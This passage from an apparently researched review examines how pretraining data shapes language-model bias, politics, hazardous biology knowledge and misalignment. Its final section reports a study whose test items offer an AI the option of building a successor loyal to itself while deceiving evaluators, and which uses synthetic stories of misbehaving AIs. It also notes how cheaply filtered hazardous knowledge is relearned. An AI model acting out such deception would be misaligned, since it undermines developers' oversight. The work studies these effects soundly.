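All of these models are small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' dose series on a larger one in published work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest in testing removal. Its main models have 3 billion parameters and train on 500 billion tokens, about twenty times as many as Li and colleagues used. The training data for one of these models excludes all documents with a safety score of 3 or more. But the paper tests only one filtering threshold and has no condition with added toxic text, so it cannot show how the effect varies with the amount of toxic text.

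The curve may change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out low-quality text helps when computing power is limited, but that large models with enough training do best with no filter and even benefit from nominally poor data. The paper measures capability rather than toxicity, but its result for large models suggests the opposite of what one would conclude from Longpre and colleagues, whose quality filters improved question answering at 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also do not expect their optimum of 10% to apply to other models, and tell developers to find the figure for each model by experiment.

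## Changing gendered pronouns and partisan text

The toxicity experiments changed text that most developers would want to remove, while two studies from 2023 changed ordinary social content. One changed the gender of pronouns during training stretches of two different lengths. The other varied the politics of news articles and forum posts, and increased the size of the corpus and the number of passes through it. Both studies made their changes at the end of training or after it, so they test the effect of changing a share of the recent text rather than a share of the whole corpus.

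### Feminine pronouns at the end of training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model on public text in a known order and saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model). Researchers can therefore return to a checkpoint, change the text that comes next, and repeat the rest of training with everything else the same.

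Biderman and colleagues studied gender bias, here the tendency to match occupations with the stereotypical gender. They took models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining 7% of the text, and trained to the end again. For the 1.4-billion model alone, they also tried the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens. The share of tokens replaced is far smaller than these percentages, which count all the text in the altered stretch, because most words are not pronouns.

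They measured bias with two tests. In their version of WinoBias, the model reads a sentence about two occupations and chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. If a mover asks a librarian where the books are, the stereotyped choice for the librarian is "her". The score is the proportion of stereotyped choices, so 0.5 means no bias. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

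Bias fell on both tests at every size. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, choices on WinoBias went from mostly stereotyped to mostly anti-stereotyped. Performance on a general language test hardly fell.

These results give little evidence of how the effect varies with the amount of altered text. Only one model was trained with two different amounts, and Biderman and colleagues plot its scores without stating whether the larger amount reduced bias more. They also leave open whether CrowS-Pairs is reliable, since its scores fluctuate during training.

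The reversal is more informative because it indicates that recent text counted for much more than its share of the total. Suppose that 80% of the pronouns for mechanics in the original text are masculine. Over the whole of training, the swap lowers this to 74% if it covers the last 7%, and to 63% if it covers the last 21%. A model that matched the average of all its training text would still favor "him" in both cases, but the masculine share in the altered stretch alone is close to zero. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reversed after only 7%, although its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had already dropped to about a tenth of its peak. It had also already trained on the same documents with their original pronouns, because it trained on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 207 billion.

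This contradicts the prediction that the order of the data matters little. But it doesn't support the few-documents account, because the swap affected a huge number of documents.

Part of the measured improvement may come from a general drift towards "her" rather than a change specific to occupations. If a test has equal numbers of masculine and feminine answers, a model that always picks "her" scores exactly 0.5 and appears unbiased. Such a drift could therefore lower the score, but it could not by itself push the score on a balanced test below 0.5.

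### Later pronoun experiments

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used a version of WinoBias in which the model sees the pronoun and has to choose the occupation it refers to, so a general preference for "her" doesn't raise the score. They tested two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, and changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model was biased. In some runs they made the pronouns feminine to counter male stereotypes, and in others masculine to counter female ones. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank in both cases and at both sizes.

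The two studies differ on whether bias falls more in larger models. Biderman and colleagues found the largest reductions in their larger models, and suggest that these learn the correlations in a corpus more strongly. Nadkarni and colleagues found a larger reduction at 1 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The larger Pythia models were more biased to begin with on CrowS-Pairs, as was the smaller OLMo model on WinoBias, so the reduction may depend on how much bias there is to remove. But Nadkarni and colleagues also trained their small model on altered text for 500 steps and their large one for only 150, so the difference between those two models may not be due to size.

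They made these changes early in pretraining but tested the models immediately afterwards, so their results are also about the effects of text the models had just seen. They repeated each run three times to account for random variation.

*Rewriting History* also has an experiment on facts, with a clearer contrast in how much data was replaced. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, one can replace the documents that mention both names. Doing this for a set of facts meant replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in a stretch of training. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name, 17% to 44% of the total, stopped the learning completely. The experiment concerns knowledge rather than propensity, but it fits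 diffuse influence well, because the obviously relevant documents accounted for only part of the learning.

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continued the pretraining of BERT and similar models on documents with balanced gender terms, instead of swapping the terms in one direction. These models fill in missing words rather than continue a text. In one BERT model, the bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. This drop is consistent with the model following the mix in its latest training text, but the study did not test different amounts of balanced text.

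### Partisan news and forum posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two finished models on political text. The models were RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues text. The researchers built six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sets of both news and Reddit posts. (The centrist Reddit corpus came from forums that are not about politics.) They removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful, to avoid creating hateful models. The left-leaning Reddit corpus had about 800,000 short posts (roughly 35 million tokens).

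Feng and colleagues scored the models with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." It gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "agree" and "disagree" as the missing word in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a reply, which a separate classifier marked as agreement or disagreement.

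Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most shifts were small. The largest that Feng and colleagues highlight came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. They report these average changes for RoBERTa:

| Further training on | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
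| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The Reddit average for social scores probably either includes shifts in opposite directions that cancel out or includes other runs. With three corpora, a single shift of 6.00 would make the average shift at least 2.00 if direction were ignored.

Feng and colleagues then tried to make RoBERTa more extreme by training it on a larger amount of partisan text and for more passes. Its economic scores stayed near the centre. Its social scores changed somewhat but did not approach −10 or 10.

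The diffuse-prior account does not predict extreme scores here, although this result seems to count against the idea that a larger dose gives a larger shift. The text in each of these runs was entirely partisan from the start, so adding more could not raise the partisan share. If 70% of the relevant posts in a left-leaning corpus reject a statement, a perfect predictor of that corpus rejects it 70% of the time, however many posts it reads. A score near −10 would require strong answers in the same direction on nearly every statement. Testing the effect of share would require keeping the number of tokens constant and mixing partisan with neutral text in different proportions.

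Feng and colleagues also compared less and more polarised text by splitting each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models ended up further from the centre after training on the later text, but there were exceptions. RoBERTa, for example, was further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones. Polarisation was not the only difference between the earlier and later Reddit corpora, because the later ones were also larger. The left-leaning corpus, for instance, grew from 237,525 posts to 558,125.

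### State media and political corpora

A more recent experiment does measure dose, by counting documents. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate versions on news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English and asked it about China's leaders and institutions.

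All three kinds of text made answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, and the scripted news had the strongest effect. After 6,400 scripted examples, the model's answer was more favourable than the base model's almost 80% of the time. The comparison with other state news suggests that the slant mattered, not just the language or the topic. But the measure counts how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a small but consistent shift could also produce a high figure.

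The 6,400 examples are few compared with a whole pretraining corpus, but the relevant comparison may be with Chinese text about politics, and Llama 2 was trained on very little of that. Waight and colleagues also searched a public training dataset for text matching state-coordinated news. They found it in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but in 3% to 24% of those that mention particular political leaders or institutions.

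In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared training corpora with models without retraining any models. In four corpora used before post-training, they classified 5% to 6% of sampled documents as leaning left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the training data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the stance of the model.

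This evidence is weaker than it looks because the corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's stances would resemble almost any of them, including ones it was not trained on. Each correlation was also calculated from only eight issues. Ceron and colleagues warn that their result does not show that changing the data would shift a model's stances proportionally.

### What a political questionnaire measures

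All this assumes that a model has a political leaning to measure, which Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give good reasons to doubt in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They gave ten chat models the political compass test and found that none reliably chose an answer unless forced. Without forcing, even the model with the most valid answers picked a valid option only 76% of the time, and several never did. Most of the invalid answers they examined stressed that an AI has no personal opinions.

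Forcing an answer did not solve the problem, because small changes in wording altered the results. When GPT-3.5 was asked for its opinion of the statements rather than how it perceived them, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift of about 3 points is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Open-ended questions changed the answers again. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that results on a German voting questionnaire also depend on the language of the prompt.

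RoBERTa and GPT-2 were not trained to decline political questions, so forced choice is less of a concern for Feng and colleagues, but wording still matters. Their average shifts of 0.6 to 1.6 points are smaller than the 3-point shift that wording alone produced in GPT-3.5, though the models and scoring methods differ. They tested alternative prompts and paraphrases on four models and judged the answers moderately stable, but Röttger and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was the least stable of the four.

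The best reply is that a corpus intervention needs only the difference between two models, not a true score for either. Write the score of model m under wording w as

S(m, w) = L(m) + B(w) + R(m, w)

where L is the model's average leaning, B is an effect of wording common to all models, and R is whatever that wording does to this particular model. If both models get the same questions, B cancels:

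S(m₂, w) − S(m₁, w) = L(m₂) − L(m₁) + R(m₂, w) − R(m₁, w)

Averaging over many wordings shrinks the R terms. Ceron and colleagues come close to this ideal, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 sampled answers to each version. The results from Röttger and colleagues are also consistent with a stable leaning, since both models in their paraphrase test stayed on the libertarian left under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires, but acknowledges that the compass measures positions in a structured test rather than free political reasoning.

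Averaging fails if further training changes how a model answers questions in general. A model that has become more likely to write "agree" after any statement could move on the compass without any change in its political leaning. Reversed statements detect this problem in a way that paraphrases do not, because a model with a real leaning should reverse its answer. Ceron and colleagues included negated and inverted statements for each item. Feng and colleagues tested paraphrases, so a general change in how the models answer could explain the smaller shifts they found.

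The researchers also have evidence from outside the questionnaire. They trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using identical examples for each version. On hate speech against Black people, the version further trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9, and the one further trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning news version scored slightly lower, at 86.2 compared with 86.9. These differences are small, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four versions at detecting hate speech against men. Still, a general habit of agreeing with statements would not explain why the versions differ by target group.

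In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Amplifying or removing this direction shifted the model's writing, which shows that partisanship in a model can affect more than multiple-choice answers. But, as with the persona directions in OLMo-3, a model can have a partisan direction without leaning either way by default.

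## Removing hazardous biology and medical text

Results from factual questions are easier to interpret than results from a political questionnaire, which has no right answers. A new score on the questionnaire can mean a new leaning or just a new way of answering. If researchers remove all the text on a topic, the model should only be able to guess at factual questions about it, and they can calculate the expected score from guessing in advance. Developers also have a practical interest in the result, because users can retrain an open model as they like, and a model that never learned dangerous facts may be harder to misuse than one that only learned not to repeat them.

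In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed biology text possibly relevant to biological weapons from the training data. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Half of the midtraining text was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and instructions with answers. They included an unusually large share of science in this stage so that the unfiltered model would have enough biology knowledge for filtering to remove.

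### A word list and a classifier

The first stage of the filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive topics, and kept only those that were common in such papers and much less common in general biology. The filter flags any document containing at least two of them. On a labelled test set that included web pages, this stage flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant.

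The second stage is a classifier that re-examines the documents flagged by the word list. The researchers set its threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that even weak signs of hazardous content would lead to rejection. It still cleared nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents. It also mistakenly rejected some documents, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

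The strong filter uses the word list alone. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents, about 43 million in total. The weak filter is identical in pretraining but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The two models' training data therefore differs only in midtraining, the last eleventh of training.

The researchers trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal. For the weak filter, they filled the gap in midtraining with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The weakly filtered model was therefore trained on more harmless text related to the filtered topic, along with any text on the topic itself that the classifier had missed.

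### Did the stronger filter do more?

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest option gives a score of 46%, so they made two stricter versions. For the robust multiple-choice version, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

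The cloze version has 1,076 questions, and the model never sees the four options side by side. Instead, for each possible answer a of n tokens to a question q, the researchers computed the average log probability per token,

(1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

and counted the answer with the highest value as the model's choice. Guessing gives 25% on both versions.

They also trained two models that used the classifier in pretraining. The next table gives the results for all four combinations, along with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

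| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list (strong) | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list (weak) | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

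Every filter brought the model's score close to chance on the cloze version. The filters removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the robust multiple-choice version. A model that sees all four options can still rule some out from general biology or from their wording. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the drop, because extra training on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model by 2 points.

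The stronger filter was not clearly more effective than the weak one. The model trained with it scored 2.3 points lower on the cloze version but 1.4 points higher on multiple choice. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points, so neither difference means much. The paper's scores for the same model also vary by up to 0.7 points between tables.

These results are weak evidence that the amount of relevant text removed makes little difference. The documents that only the strong filter removes are those the classifier classified as harmless. If it was right about most of them, both filters removed nearly the same amount of relevant text, and the strong filter just removed more irrelevant text. A test of dose would leave a known part of the relevant text in the corpus. The researchers built a much laxer filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining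 documents and 2.02% of the midtraining documents, but they did not include it in their comparison of filters.

### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models further on scientific papers about the removed topic. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards in their comparison withstood. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid those safeguards.

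The extra 300 million tokens amount to only about 0.06% of the original training, but they were highly concentrated. They came from two passes through a collection of 24,453 papers, including some that the test's creators had used to write the questions. If a model's knowledge came from a handful of documents, reading the very sources of the test twice should have restored much of it. That it did not suggests that the unfiltered model had learned these facts from many documents that stated them in different ways. (A small learning rate in the further training could also have slowed the recovery.)

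The filter removed facts, but the models could still use information given in the prompt. With a language model's help, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer from the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Preventing them from using it took a different kind of safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity whenever it processes text on the topic.

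The researchers also tried to strengthen the filtered models' ignorance by teaching them falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the 24,453 papers in two ways, once with errors that a non-expert would not notice and once with blatant nonsense made of school-level cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into midtraining. This slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple choice, but it did not help on most other measures and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers attribute this to biology-like text making the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. They also suspect that the errors did not form a coherent false belief, because the language model rewrote each paper separately.

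That second explanation suggests a difference between facts and traits. Many stories in which people lie can all push a model towards lying, even if every lie is different, whereas different wrong answers to the same factual question compete with each other.

### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from models while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They compared filters that remove whole documents with filters that remove individual tokens.

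Filtering whole documents works badly when they mix medical and other text. In the corpus of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It therefore discarded as much non-medical text as medical text, and it missed the medical passages in the documents it didn't flag.

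To filter tokens, the researchers first had to label each one. They used the internal features of another language model and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two features related to medicine. To cover whole phrases, they also marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one such feature, even weakly. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the whole corpus with little compute.

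They tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Its training loss is

−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In token removal, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model could not read it either.

They trained models of 521 million parameters on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. When token filtering and document filtering worsened the prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened the prediction of biology papers less.

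### What a 7000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, across a roughly 100-fold range of training compute. Filtering impaired medical prediction more in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, they estimated the compute slowdown at more than 7000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

These figures compare amounts of computing rather than scores. For unfiltered models, the loss on medical text falls with training compute C roughly as

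L(C) = A·C^(−α)

Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f has a medical loss of L_f. Solving the equation for C gives the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss:

C_b = (A / L_f)^(1/α)

The slowdown is C_f / C_b, where C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_b is the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. A slowdown of 7000 means the unfiltered model needs only 1/7000 of the compute.

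The ratio is so large partly because α is small. If α were 0.05, a 7000-fold slowdown would mean the filtered model's loss was 56% higher than an unfiltered model's at the same size, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean it was 19% higher. The 7000 figure also depends on extrapolation. It is nearly four orders of magnitude, but the models span only about two, so the matching unfiltered model would be smaller than any the researchers trained for the comparison.

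Loss on medical text also makes token filtering look more effective than it is, because the method acts directly on that loss, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge for loss masking. A model that has never had to predict the name of a drug will give it a low probability even where predicting it takes no medical knowledge. Exam questions are a fairer test. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models of 1.8 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing, with little or no drop in their scores on other subjects. Their answers to patients' questions were often confidently wrong. For example, one model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

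### Noisy labels and late filters

No classifier labels every token correctly. To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random. If the classifier agrees with the reference labels on a share a of the tokens, and the researchers flip a share r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Their classifier had an a of 0.89, so flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

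Filtering does not naturally tolerate bad labels. The first additional labeling errors weakened the filter most, and further errors had less and less effect. The researchers could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold to remove anything that might be medical. Models with enough training compute could still learn other subjects from the remaining text, though heavier filtering made them somewhat worse at everything.

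The noise experiment is better evidence about dose than the 7000-fold figure. Flipping labels puts a random sample of medical tokens back into training, and even a small sample restored much of the model's ability to predict medical text. Flipping labels also removes harmless tokens at random, but this shouldn't make a model better at medicine. Medical ability therefore rises steeply with the first small amounts of medical text and more slowly after that. This curve is consistent with the diffuse-prior account, because a random sample of medical tokens is spread across very many documents.

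Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering early matters, but a later start also lets more medical text through. Since even a small amount of medical text has a large effect, the extra text alone could explain the result. Comparing a filter on the first 60% of training with one on the last 60% would separate the two explanations.

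Still, the models retained some of what they learned in the first 40% of training, even though they saw no medical text after that. In the pronoun experiment by Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, changing pronouns in the last 7% of training was enough to reverse a gender association. One likely reason is that the changed pronouns contradicted the old association, whereas filtering removes text without adding any that conflicts with what the model has learned.

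### Viral proteins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. A protein language model treats a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to predict the ones hidden from it. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens, and removed viral proteins from the training data.

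Their filters are nested. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database entries), and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). These filters test the effect of removing more target data better than those in *Deep Ignorance*, because most of the extra data each wider filter removes belongs to the target category. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The widest removed 42 times as many entries but raised the loss by 0.161 nats, only about 1.6 times as much.

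Filtering harmed the prediction of some removed proteins much more than others. Most of the damage was to the prediction of proteins from human-infecting viruses, which even the narrowest filter removes. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the damage across the families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models predicted this family better than any other, so performance on it had the most room to drop.

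Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing some virus families did little harm to predictions for others. If each family mainly supports its own predictions, the overall effect depends on which families a filter removes and how well the model would have learned them. The number of entries removed is then a poor measure of dose, as the number of documents was in *Deep Ignorance*, where many removed documents had nothing to do with the test.

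Filtering lowered performance more in larger models, as in the medical experiments. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, but less than the unfiltered ones did. In one test, models predicted the effects of mutations, and their predictions were compared with laboratory measurements. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

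The damage was easy to undo. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens at every model size. The computing cost increased with size but was less than 80 dollars even for the largest model. Larger models learned faster from each step but had more lost performance to recover. Because each combination of size and filter had only one training run, the exact increase in cost from one size to the next is uncertain.

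These results do not contradict the durability O'Brien and colleagues reported, since 1.4 billion tokens is more than four times what they used. But the two teams judge durability differently. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues also think that anyone able to train a model for a few steps could train for many more, but they expect good data to be hard to obtain. For proteins, however, most of the relevant data is public.

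The protein study's results differ from Rathi and Radford's in one respect. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the reason may be that Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining, so the same amount of retraining was a smaller proportion of it. Maiwald and colleagues used the same number of pretraining tokens at every size.

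### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering made models durably ignorant of some biology, but filtering harmful text in general did not make models durably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is because knowledge is precise and comes from only a small subset of documents, which a filter can remove, while a propensity such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. This implies that a model can pick up such a propensity from nearly any kind of text, so filtering does not remove it. They tested this idea in the small experiment on models from Maini and colleagues, where filtering did little to stop later training from making the models comply with harmful requests.

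Knowledge seems to come from a large number of documents. The strong filter removed about 43 million, and even if nine out of ten were false alarms, more than four million would have been relevant. In the experiment on facts by Nadkarni and colleagues, replacing the documents that named both a country and its capital, for example, left much of the learning intact. Together with the protein results, these findings suggest that knowledge comes from a limited range of topics, but not that it comes from a few documents in the sense of the few-documents account.

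The claim that propensities survive filtering also needs qualification. When Longpre and colleagues applied their strictest toxicity filter to C4, toxic generation fell by about half, so the filter did reduce the propensity. In the models from Maini and colleagues, later training could still easily bring the behaviour out after filtering. A model's default behaviour and its resistance to retraining are different properties, and a filter could change one without changing the other.

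Another, simpler explanation for the difference in durability is that a model that can follow harmless instructions already has most of what it needs to follow harmful ones. Later training only has to change which of two familiar responses it gives, and a few examples may be enough for that. By contrast, to answer 1,000 unrelated questions about biology, a model has to learn 1,000 separate things, and learning one helps little with the rest. On this view, propensities would be easier to restore than knowledge even if both came from the same number of documents.

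The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. The biology models were larger than those from Maini and colleagues and had no assistant training, while the Maini models did. The filters and tests also differed. A cleaner experiment would train two models with the same architecture and corpus, filter a body of facts out of one model's data and a type of behaviour out of the other's, and then give both the same amount of retraining.

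Rathi and Radford suspect that their results extend to filtering out text that might make models misaligned. But their explanation of why filtered models can learn to refuse medical questions is a reason to doubt this. They suggest that such a model only has to recognise tokens it has never been trained on. Toxic text is harder to recognise in this way because it is made of words that also appear in harmless contexts. The same is true of many other traits. Dishonesty, for instance, appears in novels, court reports and advice columns, and no one could find it with a list of technical terms.

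Some traits also depend on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues classify following a particular set of principles as a propensity, but a model that has never read the principles cannot deliberately follow them. Removing the text that describes the principles would therefore remove the trait, at least until a prompt described them.

The knowledge experiments show that removing a category of text can leave a lasting gap, and that the gap can grow with the size of the model. These results may not carry over to traits, partly because removing all the relevant text has a different effect. A model with no knowledge of a topic guesses, so its score falls to 25% on a test with four options. Traits have no such floor, because a model that has read nothing about a situation is still influenced by text about similar ones.

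Knowledge and propensity should also respond differently to share. Suppose 1,000 passages in a corpus state a fact and none deny it. Doubling the corpus by adding unrelated text halves the share of those passages, but the new text doesn't contradict the fact, so the best prediction stays the same. Knowledge should therefore depend mostly on how much text about the topic a model has read, whereas a propensity should depend mostly on the balance of behaviour within the relevant text, as in the invented corpus of text about AI. The biology and medical filters did not change such a balance.

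## Removing and adding portrayals of AI

Researchers can keep a topic in the corpus and add text in which the characters behave well or badly, to change the balance between the two. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. They call their work the first controlled study of self-fulfilling misalignment, the effect that Turner's essay warned about.

### Four versions of one corpus

The study compares four base models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format.

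The unfiltered model is the control. For the filtered model, the researchers removed most text about AI. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each set of documents made up about 1% of the tokens in each training stage, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

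The filter is a list of 685 terms in nine categories. Some terms remove a document on their own, including the names of fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies, and general terms such as "LLM". The filter also removes any document that mentions both an intelligent non-human entity, such as a robot, and a negative word, such as "kills". Tice and colleagues checked the list against 529 documents that they had labelled by hand. They wanted the list to catch all 230 documents that showed such entities in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

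The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining tokens, leaving 453.5 billion of 500 billion, and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The share that portrays AIs is smaller, because the filter also caught much text that doesn't. Words such as "transformers" and "neural networks" were among its most common triggers, so it removed a lot of technical writing. It also removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a professional networking course and briefly imagines humans at war with another intelligent species. The filter was not designed to keep favourable text about AI, so it tests the effect of removing text about AI in general, not just negative portrayals.

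### Writing the questions and the documents

Each test question describes a scenario and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one example, the model has to design its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the model's own values while evaluators believe otherwise. The prompt begins with a statement that the model is an AI.

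Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety. The 2,671 Article questions come from 136 sources, including company blogs, essays, podcast interviews and *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI. The 1,503 Textbook questions come from the ten chapters of an introductory AI safety textbook. The researchers told Claude to make the misaligned option tempting and not "cartoonishly evil".

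They then had six other language models write documents based on the Article questions. On average, each question has 2,815 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and 2,780 in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents average about 740 tokens and take many forms, including research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. The models were told to explain why the AI chose one action over the other, emphasizing its preferences, without quoting the options. Many of the aligned documents therefore describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it.

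The researchers wrote no documents for the Textbook questions. A model's Textbook results should change along with the other set if the documents they did write taught it something about how AIs behave in general, but stay the same if those documents only taught it the answers to particular scenarios.

### Misalignment rates

The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, so guessing gives 50%. Each question appears in four wordings and with the options in both orders. The table shows averages over these eight versions, with standard errors of at most 2 points. The last row shows a fifth model from a supplementary experiment.

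| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| AI text removed and aligned documents added | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which was nearly as large on the Textbook questions as on the Article questions. The misaligned documents raised the Article rate by 6 points and barely changed the Textbook rate. The paper's abstract calls this a "notable increase" in misaligned behaviour, but its results section more accurately calls it modest.

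The share of the corpus that changed does not predict the size of these effects. The filter removed about nine times as much text as the aligned documents added, but it lowered the Article rate by only 14 points, while the aligned documents lowered it by 36. The two sets of synthetic documents were the same size, but one had about six times the effect of the other.

Limited room for increase does not explain this asymmetry, because a rate of 45% can rise further than it can fall. The asymmetry is even greater when measured in odds, the number of misaligned choices for every aligned one. The misaligned documents raised the odds by 28%, while the aligned documents cut them by 87%.

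The results don't support the few-documents account either. Each addition consisted of roughly 7 million documents, although these retell only 2,671 scenarios, so they are much less varied than their number suggests.

### Does a narrower share fit better?

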